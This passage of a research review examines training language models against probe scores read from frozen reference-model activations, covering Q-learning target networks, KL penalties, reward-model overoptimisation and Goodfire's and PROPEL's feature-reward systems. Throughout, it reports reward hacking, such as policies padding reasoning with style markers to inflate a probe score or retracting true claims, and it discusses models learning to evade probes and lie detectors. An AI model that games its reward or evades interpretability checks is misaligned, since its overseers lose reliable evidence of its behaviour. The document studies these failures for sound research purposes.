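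Such a correction helps the live reading. A developer can run labelled examples through both checkpoints, estimate the transformation, and adjust the old probe instead of training a new one. It is doubtful how far this works across unrelated models. Tsatsos cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. In that work, detection directions carried over between models with different hidden goals if they shared a base model, but failed between models with different bases.

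The table lists the tests by property. Only one row involves a policy trained by reinforcement learning alone, and it comes from the preliminary run.

| Property | Training step | Result | Size of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (Tsatsos) | Base to distilled or chat model | AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 | 4 base models, 8 successors, 450 prompts |
| Harmful requests (Tsatsos) | Base to reinforcement learning alone | AUC changed by at most 0.002; models barely changed | 4 checkpoints, 450 prompts |
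| Truth of short statements (Du, Li and colleagues) | Base to supervised fine-tuned or chat model | Accuracy 2.3 points below to 4.7 above the model's own probe | 3 tuned models, about 3,200 statements |
| Refusal, by steering (Du, Li and colleagues) | Base to chat model | Mostly failed; removal worked in the smallest model | 3 chat models, 200 prompts |
| Figures that chat models refuse to give (Shrivastava and Holtzman) | Base to chat model | Worked for many questions, poorly for political figures and invented names | 3 model pairs, 4 kinds of subject |
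| Real or fictional things (Nutter and colleagues) | Post-trained model to fine-tuning on synthetic documents | AUC from 0.84 to 0.65 (Qwen) and 0.82 (Llama) | 2 models, 4 behaviours each |
| Whole activations, by autoencoder (Galichin and colleagues) | Base to chat model | Unexplained variance up 2% to 3% on the same text; different features active | 6 model pairs, 3 layers each |
| Whole activations, by autoencoder (student project) | Base to mathematics or Python model | Usable for mathematics, collapsed for Python | 2 model pairs, 1 layer each |

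## Frozen copies in earlier training methods

A developer who doubts that an old probe will work on a new checkpoint can keep the old checkpoint and run the probe on that. Reinforcement learning has used frozen copies for more than a decade, mostly to keep training stable or to limit how much a model changes.

### Target networks in deep Q-learning

Deep Q-learning trains a network to choose actions, for instance in Atari video games. The network's output Q(s, a; θ) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s, where θ stands for the network's weights. A factor γ, slightly below 1, discounts rewards that come later. After each move the program observes a reward r and a new situation s′, and it shifts its estimate towards the target

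y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

where the maximum runs over the possible next actions a′. As van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, explain, θ⁻ is a copy of θ that the program renews every τ steps and holds fixed in between. This copy is the target network.

Without a frozen copy, the network's training target changes as the network is updated. Successive situations look alike, so an update that raises Q(s, a) usually raises Q(s′, a′) too, which moves the target. In an invented example, every reward is zero, so the correct estimate is also zero. The network has one weight w, its estimates are w for s and 2w for s′, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The target for s is then 1.98w. If each update closes a tenth of the gap between estimate and target, w grows by 9.8% per update, and 100 updates multiply it by about 11,500. With a frozen copy,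 the target stays at 1.98 times the starting value of w, and 100 updates multiply w by 1.98.

The next refresh would nearly double w again, so freezing slows the error's growth here but doesn't stop it. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) reviews proofs that rely on further conditions, such as truncating the estimates.

Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, show why the copy needs refreshing at all. They analyse the simple version that stores its estimates in a table. Let Eₙ be the largest error in the copy after n refreshes, and ηₙ the average error the program makes in learning that round's targets. Then, on average,

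Eₙ₊₁ ≤ γEₙ + ηₙ

Each round shrinks the old error by the factor γ and adds some new error. If the program never refreshed the copy, learning would stop one round beyond the initial guesses. The estimates become accurate because each round brings in the game's rewards, and freezing only keeps the target fixed while the network learns it. In their experiments, learning sometimes failed entirely with very short refresh intervals and succeeded slowly with long ones. They also prove that the best interval grows during training, because later rounds need more precise learning.

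A target network can be stable and still give wrong estimates. Taking the maximum favours actions whose values are overestimated. If ten actions are equally good and the errors are random numbers between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by 9/11, or about 0.82, on average. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that, even with a target network, the standard algorithm consistently overestimated its future reward on six Atari games, sometimes vastly.

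In their remedy, the current network picks the next action and the frozen copy estimates that action's value. This is the closest Q-learning comes to using a frozen network to judge another network's choices. It helps because the two networks make partly different errors. Immediately after the frozen copy is refreshed, the networks are identical, so the advantage disappears until further training makes them differ again.

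Some newer methods don't use the frozen copy. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) proved that rescaling the values inside each layer and penalising large weights can make learning converge without a target network. Its algorithm was competitive with more complex ones and up to 50 times faster than the original deep Q-learning. *Bridging the performance-gap between target-free and target-based reinforcement learning* (Vincent, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of rescaling but found that removing the target network still reduced performance by 10%, averaged over training on 15 Atari games.

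Vincent and colleagues then froze only a copy of the last layer and gave it the current network's changing activations as input, much like a fixed probe on a live model. This recovered part of the loss, and a version that learned nine rounds of targets in parallel beat the full target network by 6%. But they replace the frozen layer at regular intervals, so the result doesn't support leaving a probe unchanged on a live model. Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026) say in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* that full target networks remain the usual choice in this branch of reinforcement learning.

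### The KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Training then adjusts the policy π_θ to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π_θ(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, E is the average over prompts and the policy's responses, and β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model π_ref. The KL divergence is the average of log π_θ(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the policy's responses. Software usually estimates it token by token, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

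The penalty is used largely to keep the policy from producing text unfamiliar to the reward model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early use of the penalty on language models, says the penalty keeps the policy within the range where the reward is valid. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives much the same reason. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety in the responses.

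Suppose the only possible responses are the single tokens "yes" and "no", the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, the reward model scores "yes" at 1 and "no" at 0, and β is 0.5.

| Policy's probability of "yes" | Average reward | KL divergence | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.328 | 0.717 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.653 |

The middle row shows the optimal policy. In general, this policy is proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β), so here the reward multiplies the odds of "yes" by e², or about 7.4.

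### Why a small divergence doesn't mean equal internals

The KL penalty depends only on token probabilities. For example, a network could have two final activations, which it adds to get the log-odds of "yes". The activations (2, 0) and (0, 2) both give log-odds of 2 and a probability of 0.881. The KL divergence between two models with these activations is zero, even though the activations are at right angles. A probe on the first activation would read 2 in one model and 0 in the other.

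In real models, the output layer covers far more tokens than the activation vector has numbers, so two models that share an output layer and assign every token the same probability must have nearly the same final activation vector. Their activations can still differ in earlier layers, where probes usually read.

The average can also hide a decisive change. Suppose the reference model gives the word "not" a probability of 0.02 at one point in a 500-token response, the policy gives it 0.98, and the remaining probability in each case goes to a single alternative. The divergence at that token is 3.7 nats (units of natural logarithm). If the two models' probabilities match everywhere else, the average is under 0.008 nats per token, although the policy's response now says the opposite. The average also covers only the prompts and responses sampled in training.

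A large divergence is more informative, because two models that assign different probabilities to the same text must be computing something differently. But it doesn't show whether the difference concerns honesty, formatting or something else.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues removed the separate reward model. They rearranged the formula for the best policy to express the reward through the policy itself:

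r(x, y) = β log[π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on x

For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l to the same prompt, the last term cancels. Training then minimises

−log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

where σ converts any number into a probability. If the policy has doubled the preferred response's probability and halved the rejected one's, and β is 0.1, the expression inside σ is 0.139 and the modelled chance of the right preference is 0.535. Training therefore keeps pushing the two apart.

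In direct preference optimisation, the reference model contributes two numbers per pair of responses. The basic method uses pairs fixed in advance, so a developer could compute those numbers once and delete the reference model. The method does not compare activations. The frozen reference also does not prevent the policy from exploiting errors in what it has learned about preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes results in which this happened before the policy had gone through its training data once.

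### Training without the penalty

Researchers now differ on whether to use the penalty, particularly for reasoning models. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) cites several recent works that argue for dropping it, since a model learning long reasoning naturally moves away from its starting point. The paper still uses the penalty, for stability and variety.

The reported effects of the penalty differ. In *APO* (2025), which trained a model on images and text, the version without a penalty learned reasoning faster, but its performance later began to fall and it did worse on general benchmarks. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found that the penalty made little difference on the small Qwen3-1.7B.

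Training recipes without the penalty may not keep a reference model in memory, so a frozen reading would require extra memory to load one. Where the reference model is present, it may be compressed. Besta and colleagues note that developers often store its weights at lower precision to save memory. This rounding changes the activations, so a developer should train the probe on the same compressed copy that will later process the policy's text.

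### A warning from the same forward pass

When the reference model processes a response, it computes token probabilities as well as activations. Their average logarithm,

(1/T) Σ log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)

where T is the number of tokens, measures how likely the reference model would have been to write the response. The software has already done nearly all the work needed to get it.

Suppose the reference model's own responses to a set of prompts have an average log-probability of −0.6 per token under that model, or a typical token probability of 0.55. If the policy's responses to the same prompts average −2.5, the typical probability is 0.08. The reference model would almost never write such text, so a probe trained on its responses was probably trained on few similar examples. A developer should then have some of the new responses labelled and test the probe again.

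Although an abnormal value is a warning, a normal value is only weak evidence that the probe still works. A fluent falsehood can be highly probable, and so can a phrase repeated over and over. A policy that writes the same plausible response to every prompt would also pass if the developer checked each response separately.

### Reward models as frozen judges

The reward model is a closer precedent than the KL penalty for judging outputs through a frozen model's activations. Rafailov and colleagues describe the common design as the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint with a linear layer on top that outputs one number. This is almost a linear probe on a reference model, but training usually adjusts the whole network. Developers then typically freeze the reward model while they train the policy.

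Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens next. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimised a policy against a small model, that model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. When they simply picked the best of n responses, the change in the gold score followed

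d₁ √KL − d₂ KL

with KL measured from the initial policy. If d₁ were 1 and d₂ were 0.25, the true gain would peak at a divergence of 4 nats and be gone by 16. Their curve for reinforcement learning has a different second term but also rises and falls.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the problem to a change in the responses being scored. The reward model is trained on the starting model's responses, and an imperfect reward model can't score every response accurately. The reward model that works best on the starting model's responses is generally not the one that works best on the fine-tuned model's, even with unlimited labels for the starting model's responses.

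Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons at intervals, giving more weight to responses the current policy is more likely to write. This needs no new labels, and on summarisation and chatbot tasks it produced better policies than standard training. A developer could reweight a probe's training texts in the same way, by π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). This gets difficult for long responses. If each token is only 5% more likely under the policy, a 200-token response gets a weight of about 17,000, so a few examples dominate the fit. Flattening the weights helps but brings back some of the bias.

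Better reward models haven't eliminated over-optimisation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining on fresh human feedback slows it, but each round helps less. In the same survey, reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring a response beat answer-only models on validation tests, but their lead shrank and often reversed once policies trained against them. A probe's AUC on a fixed test set could similarly fail to predict how well the probe works once a policy trains against it. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) reports that the gap between the proxy and the true reward also grows with the capability of the model being optimised, so reassuring results from small policies deserve less weight.

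*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an extreme case from legal reasoning, in which the proxy reward was a fixed formula based on surface features such as length rather than a learned model. Over about 15,000 scored responses, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. The formula never changed, so the rise came from changes in the text, but the legal answers did not improve.

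*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lets the reward model adapt to the policy's changing hidden states instead of freezing it. In one example, an ordinary reward model had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The policy's hidden states differed between over-optimised and normal responses, so they may help to detect this kind of exploitation. But the design loses a protection that freezing offers, because training can now change both the text and the activations that the reward model receives.

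### Frozen networks that score images

Image researchers have long judged one network's output through another's activations. Their standard measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance, uses a frozen network called Inception, trained to sort photographs into the categories of the ImageNet collection. The software runs real and generated images through it and records a vector of 2,048 activations for each image. It then compares the mean μ and covariance Σ (how the activations vary together) of the two sets:

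FID = |μ_real − μ_gen|² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower distance is better. Because the network is fixed, laboratories can compare generators with the same measure for years.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, showed that this measure can improve when the images don't. From images a generator had already produced, they selected a set whose ImageNet categories, as assigned by Inception, more closely matched those of the real images. The distance fell substantially, although no image had changed. They also describe an accidental case in which FastGAN, a generator trained with the help of ImageNet features, scored about as well as the stronger StyleGAN2, although people judged its images to be worse.

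Inception learned features that helped it classify ImageNet photographs, and a generator can match those features without matching what people care about. A reference language model has much broader training and shares its origin with the policy, so the mismatch is probably smaller. But a probe on its activations has the same weakness if the probe's score depends partly on features that only correlate with truth or harmlessness.

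### Refreshing the copy

A frozen judge becomes outdated as the policy changes. In Q-learning, Pleiss and colleagues compared the current network with the frozen copy between refreshes on four small Atari-like games. In 97.8% of snapshots, the current network was closer to the next frozen copy than the old copy was. A frozen language model also becomes outdated as the policy learns facts the frozen model lacks and adopts styles absent from its probe's training data.

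Refreshing the reference model has a different drawback, which the "yes" and "no" example shows. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) resets the reference model to the current policy at regular intervals. *Scaling Up RL* also resets it, because otherwise the penalty dominates training and the policy stops improving. Suppose the policy reaches its optimum in each round and then becomes the next round's reference model.

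| Round | Probability of "yes" | KL from current reference | KL from original reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.328 | 0.328 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.073 | 0.603 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.011 | 0.676 |

After k rounds, the policy is the same as one trained for a single round with penalty β/k. Its measured divergence from the current reference model shrinks each round while its distance from the original model grows, so a developer who tracked only that divergence would think the policy had almost stopped changing.

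Refreshing the frozen reference model with a newer checkpoint of the policy would give it more of the policy's knowledge, but also whatever changes training had already made to the policy. If the policy has come to represent "Kylemore Manor" as an estate that exists, the next reference model will too, and a probe on it may no longer flag the name. Refreshing works in Q-learning because the game keeps supplying real rewards that correct the copy, but a refreshed language model is corrected only if someone checks its claims against outside evidence.

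A developer can label the policy's recent responses and refit the probe on the original checkpoint's activations, without replacing the network. Wolf and colleagues try a version of this, but refitting the probe can't add information that the checkpoint never learned.

Keeping both an old and a recent checkpoint would help with that. Pleiss and colleagues favor training examples where the frozen copy and the current network agree, which raised the median peak score on ten Atari games by 38%. For a language model, the disagreements may be more useful. If the old checkpoint's probe flags a claim and the recent one's doesn't, the policy may have learned a fact or absorbed a falsehood. Checking a sample of such claims would show which is more common.

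## Frozen activations as a reward: two systems and the dispute over them

Two systems from 2026 use probe scores on the frozen copy's activations as the reward for reinforcement learning, and never update that copy. The first trains a model to correct its own false claims, and the second trains a model to write exercises for another model.

### Training a model to correct itself

Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire call their method reinforcement learning from feature rewards. They applied it to Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter open model from Google. Checking a factual claim properly takes a web search, which is too slow and expensive to repeat millions of times during training, so they ran a large batch of checks once and trained probes to predict the results.

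The original Gemma wrote about 77,000 long answers to fact-heavy prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, picked out nearly 5 million claims and checked them with web search. It labelled 65% as supported, 23% as unsupported and the rest as undecided. Prasad and colleagues showed Gemma each unsupported claim and asked it to maintain, correct or retract it, and Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right claim.

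They trained four probes on the original Gemma's activations. One marks where each claim begins and ends, and another estimates the chance that the claim is unsupported. The other two predict whether a correction or a retraction succeeds, each with an AUC of about 0.88. The probes are small attention networks rather than linear probes (w · h + b), so they can weight some tokens more than others.

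Each round of training then works as follows.

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts.
2. The frozen original model processes the answers, and the first two probes flag claims with an estimated chance of at least 0.7 of being unsupported.
3. The policy receives each flagged claim in a fresh prompt and writes 32 attempts to deal with it.
4. The frozen model processes each attempt, and the correction or retraction probe scores it.
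5. The frozen model also judges each attempt in words. Illegible attempts get a reward of −0.2 and vague ones get 0, whatever the probe's score.
6. The update makes attempts that beat the average for their claim more likely.

Retractions are easier than corrections, so the researchers capped the reward for retractions at 0.65 and adjusted it during training to keep about 60 corrections for every 40 retractions. The run had 360 steps of 32,768 attempts each, or about 12 million attempts in total. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 if Gemini had graded every attempt.

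The KL penalty used a separate reference copy, which the researchers replaced with the current policy every 192 steps. The probes always received activations from the original Gemma.

### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues report that the full system reduced hallucinations by 58% on 999 test prompts. Their published counts, averaged over three runs, show how much each part contributed.

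| Stage | Unsupported claims per answer | Reduction, as a share of the original 17.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy, writing normally | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained policy, with its corrections and retractions inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35% |
| After also subtracting the claims it successfully corrected or retracted | 7.4 | 13% |

Only the 10% reflects a change in the policy's ordinary writing. It appears to be a side effect, since the reward scored the attempts to deal with flagged claims, not the answers themselves. The 35% comes from inserting these attempts into the answer, after which the policy makes fewer unsupported claims in the rest of it.

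More than half of this improvement doesn't require reinforcement learning. When the researchers ran the untrained Gemma with the same flagging and insertion, unsupported claims fell by about 31%. This still required the probes to find the claims, but it didn't use activations as a reward.

The trained policy also became too ready to retract true claims. Before training, Gemma kept 29% to 43% of the true claims that the probes wrongly flagged. After training, it kept at most 0.3%. The published reward rules give no credit for keeping a claim, and about one flag in eight was wrong, so the policy learned to dispute true claims along with false ones. The 13% in the table is already net of these mistakes. In about 3% of answers, a wrong retraction disrupted the rest of the text. In an answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, the policy wrote that it knew of no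 such case and then kept retracting its own statements about it.

The trained policy has learned to correct or retract flagged claims, so a retraction is poor evidence that the policy itself represented the claim as false.

Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes and the grades in the final test, so any systematic mistakes it makes would affect both. The researchers checked samples by hand to limit this problem.

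### The same probes on the policy's own activations

After training, the reward probes chose among the policy's 32 attempts about equally well using either model's activations. The table gives Gemini-graded success rates, averaged over three runs, with single attempts and the untrained model for comparison.

| Writer and method of choice | Corrected | Retracted | Total success |
|---|---|---|---|
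| Original Gemma, one attempt | 4.2% | 12.9% | 17.1% |
| Original Gemma, probes choose from 32 | 11.4% | 19.3% | 30.7% |
| Trained policy, one attempt | 16.5% | 35.7% | 52.2% |
| Trained policy, probes choose from 32 on the policy's activations | 22.9% | 32.4% | 55.3% |
| Trained policy, probes choose from 32 on the original model's activations | 22.7% | 32.7% | 55.5% |

The paper's main text describes the comparison between the two activation sources as a single-run result, but its full results list three runs, and the totals never differ by more than 0.7 percentage points.

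This is weaker evidence of probe transfer than it looks, because the choice among attempts mattered little after training. Choosing from 32 attempts raised the original Gemma's success rate by almost 14 points, but the trained policy's by only 3. The software also decided by majority vote among the 32 attempts whether to correct or retract, without using activations, before the probes chose one. Even if the probes had become much less accurate on the policy's activations, the success rate might have fallen by only a few points.

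The figures are also totals, which can hide disagreement about individual claims. If each method succeeds on 55 of 100 claims, the two could share as few as 10 successes. Comparing the two scores for each attempt would show whether the readings agree.

The policy also stayed close to the original model on factual claims in long answers, where the KL divergence averaged between 0.013 and 0.019 nats per token, and its scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. But the divergence figures don't cover the corrections and retractions, which the reward acted on and where the policy's behaviour changed much more. In an article accompanying the paper, Prasad and colleagues call the transfer result encouraging but "only a first data point".

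The probes also only predict how Gemini would grade a piece of text, so even perfect agreement with Gemini's grades would not show why the policy corrected a claim.

### Exercises of the right difficulty

Wolf and colleagues adapted the method to a different problem. Reinforcement learning needs exercises that a model solves sometimes but not always. To check whether an exercise is suitable, a developer has to let the model attempt it several times, and one attempt at a software task can take tens of minutes. Their system, PROPEL, replaces these attempts with a probe during training. One of its authors also worked on the hallucination research, so PROPEL isn't a fully independent test of the idea.

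In the coding experiment, the policy, Qwen3.5-4B, wrote puzzles, each consisting of a Python function, some inputs and a hint. A second model, the solver, received the hint and five input-output examples, and had to write a function that also worked on five hidden inputs. A puzzle counted as useful if the solver succeeded in one to three of eight attempts.

For the smaller solver, Wolf and colleagues trained a probe on the frozen Qwen3.5-4B's activations, using 3,530 labelled puzzles, half of them useful. During reinforcement learning, puzzles that broke the rules or failed to run got a fixed penalty, and the others got the probe's score. The researchers then tested the finished policy by running the solver on new puzzles, so the results below don't depend on the probe.

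| Exercises | Solver | Useful before training | Useful after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding puzzles | Qwen2.5-3B | 10.1% | 20.0% |
| Coding puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3% | 12.6% |
| Mathematics problems | Qwen2.5-3B | 24.7% | 41.9% |
| Mathematics problems | Qwen2.5-7B | 16.6% | 27.9% |
| Bugs planted in unfamiliar software | Qwen3.5-27B | 9.8% | 19.6% |

The mathematics figures cover only problems where two larger models agreed on the answer. For the software bugs, the solver had three attempts instead of eight, and a bug counted as useful if the solver fixed it in some attempts but not all.

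The probes behind these gains were mediocre, with balanced accuracy between 59% and 66%, where guessing gives 50%. A reward can be wrong about many puzzles and still move the policy in a useful direction on average. Wolf and colleagues found that the gains depended more on how widely a probe's scores varied across the original model's puzzles than on its accuracy. A probe that gives every puzzle nearly the same score gives the policy almost nothing to learn from.

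They also compared the probe with the direct method, in which the solver attempts every new puzzle during training. The direct method took 53,664 solver attempts and raised the share of useful coding puzzles to 14.0%. PROPEL reached 20.0% with 22,592 attempts, all made beforehand to label the probe's training data.

The software result is less certain because it comes from a single run, with 6 useful bugs out of 61 before training and 29 out of 148 after. The share of bugs that the solver never fixed also rose from 18% to 61%, because the probe had pushed the policy towards harder bugs and many were too hard. This problem was not visible in the average reward, which rose from 0.04 to 0.35 during the same run, partly because more of the bugs were valid.

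### One probe, one topic

The policy also learned to repeat the same kind of puzzle. With the smaller solver, sorting, the most common topic, grew from 32% to 74% of coding puzzles. A probe scores each puzzle separately, so repeating a topic doesn't lower the reward. The KL penalty discourages this narrowing, but a stronger penalty also reduced the gain in useful puzzles.

Wolf and colleagues tried scoring each puzzle with two probes and using the lower score as the reward. This helped only partly. The most common topic still made up 69% of puzzles for the smaller solver, while its share fell from 67% to 54% for the larger one. The share of useful puzzles also fell, to 17.3% and 9.8% respectively.

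A more targeted correction worked better. The researchers collected puzzles that the first probe had scored highly but that were too easy or too hard, and trained a second probe to reject them. In a single run that used the lower of the two scores as the reward, the most common topic's share returned to 32%, and 15.3% of puzzles were useful. When the second probe was the only reward, the policy switched to very easy text-manipulation puzzles, and only 1.8% were useful.

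Freezing the reference model didn't prevent any of this, because the policy simply found a kind of text that the probe favoured.

### Text from other model families

In another experiment, Wolf and colleagues kept the probe and the frozen Qwen3.5-4B but trained policies from other model families. With Mistral-7B-Instruct as the policy, the share of useful coding puzzles rose from 5.2% to 9.6%, and the share of useful mathematics problems rose from 7.4% to 26.4%. With Phi-3.5-mini, the gain on coding was smaller.

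Wolf and colleagues suggest that the probe detects properties of the exercise rather than of the model that wrote it, and the experiment supports this. They also suggest that different models represent usefulness in similar ways, but this doesn't follow. The software ran Mistral's and Phi's text through Qwen and never read those models' own activations, so the result shows only that Qwen's activations help to judge exercises by other models.

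This is a strength for PROPEL, because an exercise's usefulness depends on whether the solver can do it, not on the writer's internal state. It also fits the earlier finding that probes on one model can detect fabrications in another model's text. But it counts against treating a successful frozen reward as evidence about the policy's internal state. The same reward worked when the policy shared no training history with the reference model, so its success doesn't depend on the two models computing things in the same way.

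### What freezing changes in the gradient

A short derivation shows which kinds of cheating a frozen model prevents. Let π_θ(y) be the probability that a policy with weights θ writes the response y, leaving out the prompt for brevity. Let R(y, θ) be the reward, which may depend on the weights as well as the text. The average reward is

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y) R(y, θ)

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Training adjusts θ in the direction that raises J, which is the gradient ∇J. The product rule splits it into two terms:

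∇J = E[R(y, θ) ∇log π_θ(y)] + E[∇R(y, θ)]

The first term makes responses with a high reward more likely. The second term raises the reward of a response without changing its text. With a live reading, R(y, θ) = w · h_θ(y) + b, where h_θ(y) are the policy's own activations, so following the second term would move those activations along the probe's direction w.

Standard policy-gradient code, however, drops the second term. It treats the reward as a plain number and differentiates only the log-probabilities. A frozen reading makes the second term exactly zero, because R(y) = w · h_ref(y) + b doesn't contain θ. Prasad and colleagues say the frozen copy stops the gradient from flowing through the probes, but standard code would also stop it with a live reading.

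Freezing the reference model keeps the reward for a given sentence from changing between updates. If the reward were read from the policy's own activations, any update could change it, because the weights that set the policy's word choices also produce its activations. Training could then begin to reward a sentence that it used to penalise.

Neither arrangement corrects a mistaken score. Suppose a policy writes "I don't know the estate's name" with probability p and "Kylemore Manor" otherwise, and a poor probe on the frozen model scores them 0.6 and 0.9. Let a be the log-odds of the honest sentence, so that raising a raises p. Then

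dJ/da = (0.6 − 0.9) × p(1 − p)

which is −0.075 when p is 0.5. Each update lowers a, and the policy writes the invented name more and more often.

Suppose the reading is live and another weight, u, affects only the policy's activations, so that the score for the invented name is 0.9 + 0.1u. The derivative with respect to u is 0.1 × (1 − p), or 0.05, and the −0.075 is unchanged. Freezing removes the incentive to change u.

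### A correctness probe that rewarded a style of writing

In a Stanford course project, using a probe as a reward made a model much worse at its task. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. A simple program can check the answer. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning predicted whether its answer was correct with an AUC of about 0.98.

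Using the probe to pick the best of 16 finished answers raised accuracy by 12 percentage points. The researchers then trained the same model for 100 more steps with the probe's score as the only reward. The average probe score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while accuracy, as measured by the checking program, fell from 57% to 32%. The two measures stayed close for the first 30 steps, so a short trial would not have revealed the problem.

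Yeung and Ramaswamy say the probe read activations from a frozen reference model, but they reloaded that model every round from the latest checkpoint. Elsewhere in their report, they say the probe read the policy's own activations. In practice, the probe read activations from a copy that lagged slightly behind the policy, so both the text and the activations could change during training. They didn't test a permanently frozen model like the one in the work on hallucinations.

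A permanently frozen model might well have failed too, because the main exploit was visible in the text. In a second run, which began from the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint, the policy learned to fill its reasoning with phrases such as "let me" and "step by step". The researchers counted seven kinds of these markers and found at least three kinds in 15% of the ordinarily trained model's responses and in all of the second run's. In the ordinary model's responses, the markers correlated with correct answers, and the probe had apparently learned to use them. After the policy was trained on the probe's score, that correlation almost disappeared.

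Running the final responses through the original checkpoint would show how much of the rise in score came from the text alone. Yeung and Ramaswamy don't report this comparison.

They do report that the probe's direction began to influence the policy's answers. Pushing activations along that direction had no clear effect before this training, but afterwards it gave accuracy 8 points higher than pushing them in a random direction. The test used only 97 starting points, and the effect reversed with a larger push, so the result could be due to chance.

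The collapse did not occur when the researchers multiplied the probe's score by the checking program's score. The program gave wrong answers at most 0.1, so their combined score could not exceed 0.1, however they were written. Prasad and colleagues also combined their probes with other judgements, but those covered legibility and specificity, not truth.

The two experiments differ in too many other ways to credit freezing for their different outcomes. Gemma is 24 times larger, its probes were more complex, and its KL penalty was 20 times stronger. It could also earn reward easily and honestly by withdrawing a claim it couldn't correct, while a Countdown player has to find the answer. No published study seems to have trained the same policy twice, with a frozen reading as the reward in one run and a live reading in the other.

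### The dispute over training on internals

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argues for using interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, to guide training. Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again. Goodfire wants them to see what a model is learning from each example and choose which lessons it keeps. The company sells tools for this, so it has a commercial interest in the question.

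The essay accepts that a model trained naively against a probe will learn to fool it. It recommends not working against gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights. If the training text is full of pirate talk, for instance, removing a pirate direction from the updates fails because the model learns the style another way. A reward is more likely to work when the desired behaviour is easier to learn than evasion. The essay cites the frozen model in the hallucination work as an example and reports that it kept working over billions of tokens. That figure is consistent with the published settings of 12 million attempts at about 180 tokens each, or roughly 2 billion tokens.

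Two of Goodfire's founders consider the techniques immature and probably unsuitable for today's frontier models, according to their interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *Don't Fight Backprop*.

The main objection is that training on a model's internals could make them unreliable for checking the model. *goodfire and training on interpretability* argues that optimisation pressure on any interpretability technique eventually degrades it. If a developer trains a model against a lie detector until it no longer detects lies, the model may have become honest or may have learned to lie undetected. Telling these apart requires a second detector that played no part in training. Experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to defeat probes show that evasion is possible.

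When the probe reads a frozen model's activations, its score on the finished policy's text is weak evidence that training worked, because the policy was trained to raise that score. Switching the probe to the policy's own activations makes the check only somewhat more independent, because training still selected the text. The evidence that hallucinations fell comes from Gemini's web searches, and the evidence that PROPEL's exercises improved comes from running the solver.

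Some interpretability researchers reply that all training optimises an imperfect measure of what developers want, and that nobody has shown internals to be a worse target than outputs. Interpretability also includes many methods, so one may fail while others keep working. These researchers doubt that current methods are reliable enough to serve as a final test, so it is hard to say how much would be lost if training undermined them. They also note that some goals are hard to define through outputs alone, such as behaving well for the right reasons and not just because someone is watching.

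They worry more about repeatedly retraining a probe during training, which might teach a model to represent things in ways no probe can read. That concern applies mainly when the activations come from the model being trained. If the activations come from a frozen model, retraining the probe changes which texts earn a reward but puts no direct pressure on the policy's representations.

Critics answer that developers tend to adopt a useful method until someone proves it harmful, when they should have to show it is safe first. This worry about incentives seems fair, but it supports testing these methods before using them widely rather than banning research on them.

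The two sides disagree less about what to do in practice. Goodfire suggests training with one set of interpretability techniques and testing with another. Under a stricter proposal from the 2026 debate, developers could train on any measure, including internal ones, as long as they hold back other measures whose errors are unrelated to it.

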